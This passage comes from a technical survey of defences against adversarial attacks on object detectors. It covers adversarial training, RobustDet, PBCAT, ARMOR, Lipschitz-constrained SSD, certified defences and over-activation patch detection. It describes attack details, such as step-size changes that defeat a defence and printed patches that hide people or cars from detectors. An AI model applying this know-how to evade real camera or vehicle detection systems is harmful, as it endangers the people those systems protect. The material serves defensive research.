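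Attacking the sum of the classification and localization losses raises the total loss more than attacking either loss alone, and this is always true in a linear model. Zhang and Wang train on the single-loss attacks, so their perturbations are weaker by the measure in the min-max formula. They argue that this is worthwhile because the detector trains on each kind of attack without interference from the other.

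The table compares five ways of training SSD on PASCAL VOC, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 in training and testing. It gives the mAP on clean images, under PGD attacks on each loss term, and under DAG and R-AP.

| Training | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Attacks on the sum | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
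| Class attacks only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box attacks only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Stronger of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

The detector in the last row performs best or nearly best under every attack, and it keeps 40% of the original accuracy under a class attack. However, its clean mAP is 24.1 points lower than the ordinary detector's, a loss of a third. On COCO, clean mAP fell from 39.8 to 27.8, and mAP under R-AP rose from 2.8 to 16.5. Small objects and objects that resemble another class remained difficult.

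Later tests cast doubt on the benefit of choosing between the two attacks. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retrained SSD with and without this selection, starting from a detector already trained on clean images. Choosing the attack by task gave an mAP of 55.3 on clean images and 19.6 under a classification attack, while plain attacks on the summed loss gave 54.8 and 20.7. A third method, which corrects for classes that appear more often in an image, did no better. Choi and Tian's similar selection scheme for YOLOv4 also gained very little on COCO_traffic. How training handles the conflict between the two tasks' gradients seems to matter less than Zhang and Wang's comparison suggested.

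### RobustDet: separate filters for attacked images

Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, attributed the drop in clean accuracy to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. When they trained a detector produced by Zhang and Wang's method a little further on clean images, its loss rose on most attacked images. Further training on attacked images raised the loss on clean ones even more. In the first few layers, the weight gradients from the two kinds of image sometimes pointed in opposite directions.

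Their detector, RobustDet, therefore uses different filters for the two kinds of image. A small network, the discriminator, first examines the image and outputs M probabilities π₁ to π_M. Each convolutional layer stores M versions of its filters and mixes them in these proportions:

θ = Σᵢ πᵢ θᵢ

Suppose a filter weight is 0.6 in the first stored version and 0.1 in the second. If a clean image produces the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the layer uses a weight of 0.55. If an attacked image produces 0.2 and 0.8, it uses 0.20. Training pushes the discriminator to give similar probabilities for images of the same kind and clearly different probabilities for clean and attacked images. In an extended version of RobustDet, an additional network rebuilds the clean image from the detector's features during training, which encourages the detector to produce the same features for an attacked image as for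 its clean original.

RobustDet's reported results were far better than those of earlier methods. On PASCAL VOC, it had a clean mAP of 75.4, only 2.1 points below an ordinary SSD, and scored 41.5 under a class attack and 45.2 under a box attack. The extended version scored 45.9 and 49.1 under the same attacks. On COCO, RobustDet's clean mAP fell by 5.3 points, and it scored 20.6 under a class attack.

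These results did not hold under a small change to the attack. Li and colleagues attacked the released RobustDet model with the same budget of 8/255 and changed only the PGD step size, from 8 to 2. Under the class attack, mAP fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD.

PGD searches coarsely when its step size equals the budget. If the attack starts from the original image, the first step moves each pixel value to the edge of its budget. After later steps, the value can only be at either edge or back at its original value. With steps of 2, PGD can also reach the values in between and recompute the gradient there.

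According to Li and colleagues, RobustDet's discriminator worked only on large perturbations, and attacks that took several small steps easily evaded it. An attacked image that passes as clean is then processed with the filters meant for clean images, which had little training against attacks. Using separate filters preserved accuracy on clean images, but it probably also made this failure so complete.

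Later work still cites the original figures. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes RobustDet as more accurate than earlier methods on both clean and attacked images, with a gap of at best 20 points between clean and attacked accuracy. In the re-test, the gap was almost 75 points.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Detectors usually start from a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet images. Earlier robust detectors started from a backbone pretrained on clean images and used adversarial examples only during detection training, so their initial features were vulnerable to attack. This approach also relies on detection data for all of the adversarial training, which needs many images, and the usual PASCAL VOC training set has only 16,551.

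Li and colleagues kept the detector's structure but started from a ResNet-50 backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet. Such backbones can be downloaded. They then trained the whole detector on attacked images, setting the backbone's learning rate to one tenth of the rate for the other parts to preserve its robustness.

FreeAT speeds up adversarial training by using the gradients from a single backward pass to update both the weights and the pixels. It repeats each batch of images four times, strengthening the perturbation with each repetition, and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. Detectors trained this way were about as robust as those trained with full PGD, which took many times as long.

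The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC. Both adversarially trained versions used attacks on the summed loss. The test attacks had a budget of 8/255 and took 20 steps of 2/255.

| Training | Clean | Class attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

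The robust backbone improved accuracy by 11.2 points on clean images and 13.2 under the class attack, halving the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. With the backbone completely frozen, mAP was still 64.5 on clean images and 30.0 under the class attack, so most of the robustness came from ImageNet rather than the detection data. Later training can destroy that robustness. When the backbone learned at the full rate with the same optimiser, mAP dropped to 54.2 on clean images and 21.2 under the class attack, little better than with an ordinary backbone.

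To compare backbones with detection heads, Li and colleagues trained the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage, anchor-free FCOS, and DN-DETR, a faster-training version of DETR, on COCO. They also replaced ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, which is similar in size but resists attacks better on ImageNet. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on clean images and, after the slash, under a class attack with a budget of 4/255.

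| Detector | No defence | Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

With the same robust ResNet-50, the three detectors differ by at most 2.5 points under attack. Switching to ConvNeXt-T adds 4.3 to 6.9 points. Part of this gain comes from ConvNeXt-T being a better backbone in general, since clean accuracy rises by a similar number of points. But the relative gain is larger under attack, at 27% for Faster R-CNN compared with 12% on clean images.

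Li and colleagues then shifted computation from the heads to the backbone by adding backbone layers and shrinking the heads. This gained another 0.8 to 1.6 points under attack without slowing the detectors. The remaining errors were mostly missed objects and background mistaken for objects. Small objects were worst affected, with COCO scores of only 5 to 6 under attack with ResNet-50, whichever head the detector used.

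### PBCAT: patches and faint perturbations together

A detector trained on faint perturbations of the whole image may still fail on a printed patch, which changes few pixels but by large amounts. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the robust-backbone recipe to defend against patches and patterned clothing.

PBCAT trains on a combination of two perturbations:

δ = M ⊙ δ_patch + δ_global

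The global part covers the whole image and changes no pixel value by more than 4/255. The patch part can change values by up to 64/255, but only where the mask M is 1. PBCAT builds this mask in three steps:

1. It gives each object a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so that the detector also sees objects without one. The patch is a square whose side is about 28% of the diagonal of the object's box. For a box of 60 × 80 pixels, with a diagonal of 100, the side is 28 pixels and the square covers one sixth of the box.
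2. It places the square at a random position near the middle of the box. If the position were always the same, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch.
3. It divides the square into 64 smaller squares, measures the average size of the loss gradient in each, and keeps the 32 with the largest. If four small squares had averages of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the mask would keep the first and the third.

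Earlier patch training for classifiers tried many patch positions to find a good one, and the computation for this search would grow with the number of objects in an image. PBCAT gets the gradients for all objects from the backward pass that FreeAT needs anyway. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the earlier recipe.

Li and colleagues trained detectors on all 80 COCO classes but mainly tested how well they detect people. They applied one attack, the patch by Thys and colleagues, to photographs from the Inria Person dataset. The other two attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, cover most of a rendered person's clothes with a repeating pattern and a camouflage-like pattern, respectively. The attacker had full access to each defended detector. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5 (AP50). In it, "standard" means adversarial training only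 on faint perturbations across the whole image.

| Detector | Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | no defence | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | standard | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | no defence | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | standard | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | no defence | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
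| DN-DETR | standard | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT has the highest score in every column for all three detectors. It reduced Faster R-CNN's AP50 on clean Inria images of people only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4.

Under the patch attack, FCOS trained with PBCAT reaches an AP50 of 58.0. This is 28.1 points above standard adversarial training but only 4.1 above no defence, because standard adversarial training made FCOS much more vulnerable to the patch. PBCAT helps FCOS mainly against the clothing attacks, which reduce the undefended detector's AP50 to almost zero. DN-DETR remains weak against AdvTexture. Li and colleagues trained FCOS and DN-DETR with smaller and fainter patches than Faster R-CNN, which could explain some of the uneven results.

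Switching on PBCAT's components one at a time for Faster R-CNN shows what each contributes.

| Training perturbation | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patch and global perturbation | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected small squares and global perturbation | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

The full method's AdvTexture score is 63.3 in this comparison and 60.2 in the main one, and the study does not explain the difference. Training on square patches alone did not protect the detector, even against a patch. Most of the protection against the patch comes from the global perturbation, and most of the protection against clothing comes from selecting small squares by gradient. Choosing half of the small squares at random instead of by gradient lowered the three scores to 59.0, 14.2 and 47.0, so a broken-up pattern alone does not give the same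 protection.

Training with larger patches can make a detector less robust to patterned clothing. When Li and colleagues doubled the side length of the squares in a version with 16 small squares, AP50 under the AdvTexture clothing attack fell from 50.8 to 24.6. They suspect that a large, strong patch hides so much of the object that the detector has too little left to learn from.

PBCAT's lead is smaller for objects in general. In a test on COCO with a PGD patch in every box, Faster R-CNN reached an AP50 of 37.8 with PBCAT and 30.7 with standard training. For FCOS and DN-DETR, the lead was about one point. Li and colleagues also tested detectors on four videos of people wearing real patterned clothes. They report that the PBCAT detector found the people in most frames, whereas the undefended one often missed them.

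They left out YOLO because no adversarially trained versions of its backbones were available, and they consider such a backbone necessary for successful adversarial training. Their study therefore doesn't cover the detectors that many real-time systems use.

### Patches retrained against hardened detectors

Once a manufacturer has hardened a detector against one patch, an attacker with access to the new weights can compute another. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeated this exchange over several rounds with YOLOv10. They call a patch computed on the original detector a first-order patch, and the detector trained on that patch a first-order detector. A second-order patch is computed on the first-order detector, and so on.

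In each round, the detector trained on COCO for 100 epochs, with a 25% probability of a patch being pasted onto each person. The experiments varied the number of new patches per round (one or three) and whether training also included patches from earlier rounds.

Hardening barely lowered AP for people on clean images, which stayed at 0.58 to 0.59 in the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no old ones. Plain grey squares in place of patches lowered it to 0.52 by covering part of the body. Bayer and colleagues subtracted this effect to measure only the additional loss. They tested with patches computed in the same way as the training patches but not used in training. In the simplest version, the additional loss averaged 0.10 over all combinations of patches and detectors, with a maximum of 0.16.

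Using three patches per round helped, but detectors lost some of their resistance to patches from the previous round. Keeping all earlier patches in training prevented this. The hardened detectors then performed better on average, but patches computed against them still reduced their performance. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough against such patches.

That conclusion is too broad for this experiment. In the min-max formula, the attack adapts to the weights throughout training, and PBCAT updates its perturbation with every weight update. Here, the patches stayed fixed for a whole round, so the detector could learn to ignore a few specific patterns. The test patches were also smaller relative to the person than the training patches. In the PBCAT tests, the attacker also computed new patches against the finished detector. Those results show that better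 training can preserve much more accuracy, although the tests did not use YOLO and included only one such round.

Retraining a detector can also help attackers produce patches that work better against other detectors. Bayer and colleagues tested the patches on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors, from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. When the hardened detectors had trained on all earlier patches, later patches tended to do more damage to these other detectors, though the damage rose and fell between rounds. When training left out the earlier patches, the second round produced stronger patches than the first, but the effect then weakened. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to compute, which limited the study to a few rounds. Bayer and colleagues warn that other settings could produce stronger patches.

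### ARMOR: training with a few hundred images

Adversarial training needs more data than many users have. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a fixed camera that looks down on a street, with 780 labelled images for training and 63 for testing. The attacker puts a printed patch on a car's roof to hide the car from a YOLOv3 detector. Adversarial fine-tuning on this data was highly unstable and gave poor results throughout.

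ARMOR trains on patches of random pixels instead of solving the inner maximization, so it is not adversarial training in the strict sense. Training has three phases. The first uses ordinary images with simulated weather. The second blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a random patch on each car, which should make the detector rely on the car rather than the street around it. But the detector could learn that anything not black is a car, so the third phase mixes in images with their normal backgrounds.

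The table shows the effect of adding each component. Confidence is the detector's average score for the real cars, and the usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.5. The attacker makes the transfer patch using the original detector and the defence-aware patch using the defended one.

| Training | Confidence, clean | Confidence, transfer patch | Confidence, defence-aware patch | AP, clean | AP, defence-aware patch |
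|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| With black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| With the mixed phase (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Training on random patches alone helped only a little against the defence-aware patch, as expected, since random patterns differ from optimised ones. Training on black backgrounds raised confidence far more but caused many false detections, which the mixed phase removed. Wang and colleagues also tested four other defences, and detection confidence against a defence-aware patch was at most 0.30 with each.

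ARMOR's AP is 0.97, barely above the 0.95 from ordinary training. AP depends on how the boxes rank, not on their absolute scores, so the attacked cars must still have ranked above nearly all false detections. On this one street, an operator could probably recover many of the missed cars just by lowering the threshold. ARMOR's advantage is that the operator doesn't need to change the threshold.

That advantage shrinks under a better attack. The defence-aware patch in the table started from the transfer patch. When Wang and colleagues started from random pixels instead, ARMOR's average confidence fell from 0.62 to 0.48. With a printed transfer patch on a real car, confidence was 0.75 for ARMOR and 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning. In a test with moving toy cars and no patch, motion blur lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect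 that blur affects ARMOR more because ARMOR relies heavily on the appearance of the car itself, which blur changes.

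## Bounded sensitivity and certified detection

Adversarial training teaches a detector to resist the perturbations that the training attack finds, but a different attack may find others. Another approach limits how much any small perturbation can change the network's output. If the limit is tight enough, a defender can prove that no attack within a given perturbation budget will succeed.

### The Lipschitz constant

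A function g has a Lipschitz constant of L if, for every input x and every perturbation δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖δ‖₂

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its output never moves more than L times as far as its input, with both distances measured as Euclidean lengths. For example, the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ has a Lipschitz constant of 5, so a perturbation of length 2 can change it by at most 10. It reaches this maximum when x₁ rises by 1.2 and x₂ by 1.6.

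Whether such a change matters depends on the gap between the scores. Suppose a network with a constant of 1 gives a box a score of 7 for "car" and 4 for "background". At worst, a perturbation of length 2 lowers the "car" score by 1.41 and raises the "background" score by 1.41. This narrows the gap by 2.83, so the "car" score is still higher by 0.17. A perturbation of length 3 could narrow the gap by 4.24 and change the label. If the constant were 10, a perturbation of length 0.25 could change the label.

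Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable, but it can't exceed the product of the layers' constants. For twenty layers that each have a constant of 2, this bound is over a million, which is too loose to be useful. If every layer has a constant of 1, the whole network's constant is at most 1.

### LipSSD

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the one-stage detector SSD from layers of this kind. A convolution multiplies its input by a matrix, and its constant is the largest singular value of that matrix. Dividing the weights by this value would bring the constant down to 1, but it would also weaken signals in other directions. If a layer scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.5, the division reduces these factors to 1 and 0.17. After several such layers, the weaker signal and its gradient almost disappear.

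LipSSD avoids this by bringing all singular values close to 1. It rescales the reshaped weight matrix M and then repeats the step

M ← (3/2) M − (1/2) M Mᵀ M

which turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00 in four steps.

LipSSD also replaces the usual activation function, ReLU, which discards information by setting negative values to zero. Its replacement sorts the values within small groups, so that (3, −2) becomes (−2, 3) and keeps its length. Most pooling layers output the Euclidean length of the values in a window, for example 5 for the values 3, 4, 0 and 0. One ordinary pooling layer with overlapping windows remains and has a Lipschitz constant of 3. LipSSD constrains the head that predicts classes but not the head that predicts boxes, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can handle regression.

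A temperature τ in the classification loss controls the balance between accuracy and robustness:

L_cls = (1/τ) · CE(τ f(x), y)

Here f(x) is the list of class scores and CE is the cross-entropy. With two classes and a gap of 2 between their scores, the probability of the correct class is 0.88 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 5. At the higher temperature, the loss is already almost zero, so further training barely widens the gap. A lower temperature therefore produces wider gaps, which are harder to close, but it reduces clean accuracy.

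Lébé and colleagues also tested SLipSSD, a version that rescales the output of each convolution, which improves accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant. The table gives the mAP on PASCAL VOC at an IoU of 0.5 under white-box attacks with a Euclidean budget of 3. The attacks include PGD on the class and box losses, DAG, and TOG with three goals.

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
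| None (clean) | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| Class loss | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| Box loss | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| Fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| Vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| Mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

LipSSD is far more robust than SSD even though it wasn't trained on attacked images, but its clean mAP is 22.1 points lower. Part of this gap may come from its backbone, which can't be initialized with ordinary pretrained weights.

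The budget is also smaller than in most earlier tests. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 3 spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image changes each value by about 1.5 brightness levels. A budget of 8/255 per value allows a length of up to 16.3 on the same image.

Lébé and colleagues then combined SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training, which uses attacks on the class and box losses. They tested the resulting models against perturbations with a Euclidean norm of at most 5.

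| Attack | SLipSSD | SSD, adversarially trained | SLipSSD, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 65.1 | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| Class loss | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Box loss | 7.2 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.7 | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Fabrication | 8.3 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing | 7.3 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelling | 13.6 | 38.4 | 53.7 |

Adversarial training alone is much more effective than SLipSSD's constraints alone, at almost the same clean accuracy. Combining them helps against the four attacks not used in training, but the headline gain of "up to 15 points" applies only to the mislabelling attack. The gain is 5.2 points against DAG, 3.6 against fabrication and 1.6 against vanishing, while mAP falls slightly under the two attacks used in training. The comparison does not include LipSSD, which is more tightly constrained.

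The constraints reduced clean accuracy much less on two specialised datasets. On KITTI's road scenes, clean mAP was 76.8 for LipSSD and 79.8 for SSD, and the class attack reduced these scores to 65.3 and 22.9. On LARD, a set of simulated views of runways from aircraft, clean mAP was almost the same (94.8 for LipSSD and 95.1 for SSD), but the class attack still reduced LipSSD to 22.4 and SSD to 2.6.

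These tests used a budget of 1 on images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. If spread evenly, that budget changes each pixel value by only 0.14 brightness levels. On KITTI, raising the budget to 3 lowered LipSSD's mAP under the box attack from 70.4 to 48.9, and SSD's from 27.5 to 7.0.

The approach also worked on FCOS, another one-stage detector. On LARD, it raised mAP under the class attack from 16.0 to 67.1 but lowered clean mAP from 96.5 to 88.8. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD but no longer to run, because the final weights fit into ordinary convolutions. Lébé and colleagues did not try transformer detectors because limiting the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is still an open problem.

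The robustness claimed for LipSSD is only empirical. A bound on how much the class scores can change does not limit how far a box can move, and the box head has no bound of its own. Even if it had one, a proof would have to track every box through the confidence threshold and NMS, where a tiny change in one score can decide which box is kept. The results therefore cover only the six attacks tested, and a stronger attack could do more damage.

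### Median smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change a prediction by more than a stated amount. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) presented what they believe was the first certified defence for object detectors. Their method, median smoothing, works with an existing detector without retraining.

Median smoothing makes 2,000 copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and runs the detector on every copy. It then outputs the median of the 2,000 results for each box coordinate. A mean would be harder to certify because a few extreme results could shift it a long way.

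Let h_p(x) be the value below which a share p of the results for one coordinate fall, so that the median is h₀.₅(x). For any perturbation δ shorter than ε,

h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x)

a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44. For the median, a is then about 0.075 and b about 0.925.

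Suppose the median for a car's left edge is 120 pixels, 7.5% of the results are below 117, and 7.5% are above 124. An attack shifts the distribution of noisy images, but the new distribution still overlaps the old one enough that an outcome occurring in 7.5% of the original copies can occur in at most half of the shifted ones. At most half of the new results can therefore be below 117, so the median cannot fall below that value. By the same argument, it cannot rise above 124. Because 2,000 samples give only an estimate, the method uses slightly wider bounds that each hold with 99.999% confidence.

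To certify a box, the method combines the bounds on its four edges in all 16 possible ways and takes the lowest IoU with the real object. If the object is 100 × 100 pixels and each edge of a correctly placed box can move by 10 pixels, the worst case is an 80 × 80 pixel box with an IoU of 0.64, which passes the threshold of 0.5. If each edge can move by 20 pixels, the lowest IoU is 0.36 and the certificate fails. The class label must also stay the same.

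The noisy copies can produce different numbers of boxes in different orders, so the method has to match boxes across copies. It groups them by class and by location in a 3 × 3 grid, then sorts them by position. A separate network removes most of the noise before detection; without it, clean AP would be 9.49 instead of 32.04.

Even with these measures, smoothing lowered YOLOv3's clean AP on COCO from 48.66 to 31.93 at an IoU of 0.5. Certified AP, the guaranteed minimum under any perturbation shorter than 0.36, was only 4.21. Faster R-CNN was slightly more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but its certified AP was 1.54.

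Chiang and colleagues suspect that the smoothed detector's true robustness is much higher than the certificate guarantees, because the DAG attack lowered its recall by only 1.1%. This is weak evidence, since the attack took 20 steps and estimated its gradients from only five noisy samples. The certificate also requires a lot of computation, with 2,000 runs of the detector for each image.

### Passing intervals through the network

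Another way to certify a prediction is to calculate the range of values that each activation can take. If x₁ is between 7 and 9 and x₂ is between 4 and 6, then 2x₁ − x₂ is between 8 and 14. Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer through to the output. The ranges tend to become too wide, because the calculation ignores relationships between activations and includes combinations that cannot occur.

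Lébé and colleagues cite two 2025 certification results for detectors. VerifIoU calculates the worst possible IoU for detectors that find a single object. Nirala and Sarkar used interval bounds to train and certify a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in 128 × 128 pixel crops. Their certificate covers changes to each pixel value up to a fixed limit, the kind of budget used in most attacks on detectors. Lébé and colleagues consider both methods too limited for large detectors and datasets.

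### Certificates against patches

These limits on faint perturbations don't suit printed patches, because changing a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum gives a perturbation of length 1, well above the 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certified. Certificates against patches instead limit the size of the altered area, which is kept small, and allow any change within it.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where objects are. Each feature in the second network depends on only 33 × 33 pixels, and neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels can therefore affect at most 64 (8 × 8) of the 2,304 features. The network also replaces negative evidence with zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object can at most erase the evidence from those 64 features.

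DetectorGuard raises an alert if the second network finds a cluster of evidence where the detector outputs no box. It accepts the detection if only the detector finds an object, so mistakes by the less accurate second network do little harm on clean images. With YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC, clean AP fell from 92.9 to 92.4, but DetectorGuard raised a false alert on 4.0% of clean images.

To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal try every allowed patch position, erase all the evidence the patch could affect, and check whether enough remains to form a cluster. If an object is certified, DetectorGuard is guaranteed to either detect part of it or raise an alert. An attacker who wants only to interrupt detection can still succeed by triggering alerts.

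*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for alerts. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and masks each side of every line in turn, then runs the detector on the resulting 120 masked images. If a line does not cross the patch, one of its two masked images hides the patch completely. If the detector finds part of the object in that image, the patch cannot affect that detection.

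ObjectSeeker then has to remove duplicate boxes without letting the attacker exploit this step. It discards a box from a masked image only if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than 60% of it. Suppose a masked image gives a 5,000-pixel box that lies entirely within a 10,000-pixel object. An attacker could get this box discarded by creating a false box in the full image, but the false box would have to cover more than 3,000 pixels of the original box. The final output therefore always includes a box that covers at least 30% of the object.

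The table gives certified recall, the percentage of real objects with a guarantee against one square patch covering 1% of the image. Both defences use the same YOLOR detector, set to find 80% of objects in clean PASCAL VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images. "Far" means the patch is more than a tenth of the image's height and width away from the object, and "over" means the patch overlaps it.

| Defence | VOC, far | VOC, close | VOC, over | COCO, far | COCO, close | COCO, over |
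|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, any class | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| ObjectSeeker, correct class | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

ObjectSeeker certifies far more objects and lowers clean AP by only about one point. But if the attacker can put the patch on the object, more than four fifths of objects are not guaranteed to be detected with the correct class. Small objects are difficult to certify, and Xiang and Mittal found that 44% of COCO objects are smaller than a 32 × 32 pixel patch.

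The rates also depend on a generous definition of success, under which detecting any part of the object counts. Even a box around the whole image would count if it had the right class. When Xiang and colleagues required the box to cover more of the object, certified recall fell sharply for patches on objects but changed little for patches far from them until the requirement became strict.

Both guarantees cover attacks that hide objects, but not attacks that fabricate them. The main results also assume a single patch. ObjectSeeker is not useful against patterned clothing because masking the whole pattern would hide most of the person.

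The 120 extra runs of the detector make ObjectSeeker slow on a single graphics card. Xiang and colleagues estimate that it could process 25 PASCAL VOC images per second with eight cards and other optimisations.

### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Their argument is mainly about classifiers, but much of it applies to detectors.

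A certificate shows how far an input is from one with a different prediction, but not whether the current prediction is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label with a probability of 0.75 would be useless, yet every image would receive a certificate. An attacked image can also receive a certificate. If an attacker exceeds the certified budget and changes a stop sign's label, the wrong label may be just as stable as the correct one was.

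Researchers can calculate certified recall on test images because they have the ground-truth boxes. ObjectSeeker's certification needs those boxes and an assumed patch size, so a camera operator cannot use it to determine which objects in a live image have a guarantee.

A certificate for one kind of perturbation may also cover very little of another. Chiang and colleagues certified perturbations up to an L2 length of 0.36. The usual limit of 8/255 per value allows a length of 16.3 on a small image, about 45 times as much. Rotating the image is a different kind of change from either. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search for adversarial examples, so they recommend restricting access to the certificates.

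Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that a certificate improves security even without providing complete protection, but argue that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences. Another reply is that certificates are still research tools for technical users, who can be expected to understand their limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that people without this background will eventually rely on certificates too.

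The first reply is persuasive for detectors. RobustDet's reported robustness collapsed when other researchers changed the attack's step size. A correct certificate would still hold after such a change, as long as the attack stayed within the stated limits. ObjectSeeker's 58.9% for distant patches on PASCAL VOC is therefore stronger evidence than a similar score against a few known attacks, but it applies only to those test images and that kind of patch.

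## Recognising or removing an attack in the input

Some defences check each image for signs of an attack and leave the detector unchanged, whereas adversarial training and Lipschitz constraints require new weights. Some of these checks raise an alert, as the Hadamard-coded outputs were also meant to do. Others cover the suspicious part of the image and run the detector on the rest. Covering works for patches, which occupy a definite area, but not for a faint perturbation spread over every pixel.

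### Over-activation inside the network

A patch covers a small part of the image but has to change outputs that also depend on the rest. Suppose a score is the sum of contributions from 100 positions on a feature map, each normally equal to 1, and the patch controls four of them. To bring the score to zero, each of the four must contribute −24. With weights of ordinary size, this requires activations about 24 times as large as usual.

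Several studies have observed such peaks. *LanCe* (2019) described patches against image classifiers as patterns with no recognisable content that produce abnormal activations. In *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) used the peaks to locate patches. Their defence, Z-Mask, works in four steps:

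1. It standardises each activation by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on 500 clean images. In a channel with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 5 becomes 6.
2. It averages these values over a large window and then over smaller ones, using each result to weight the next. A single 6 among zeros shrinks to 0.67 in a 3 × 3 window, but a solid block of sixes stays at 6. This removes isolated peaks and keeps connected regions. Averaging the absolute values over all channels then gives one heat map per layer.
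3. It combines heat maps from early and deep layers. The early ones outline a patch accurately but also respond to harmless objects. The deep ones respond mainly to patches but locate them only roughly, so Z-Mask keeps the early-layer regions that the deep layers confirm.
4. If the remaining activity exceeds a threshold, it blacks out those pixels and runs the detector on the masked image.

Only the thresholding in the last two steps needs training on patched images, and it has just eight parameters besides the final threshold.

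The table gives the COCO mAP, multiplied by 100, for square patches of three sizes. The attack patches were designed to raise the class loss, and the random patch was the same size as the largest of them.

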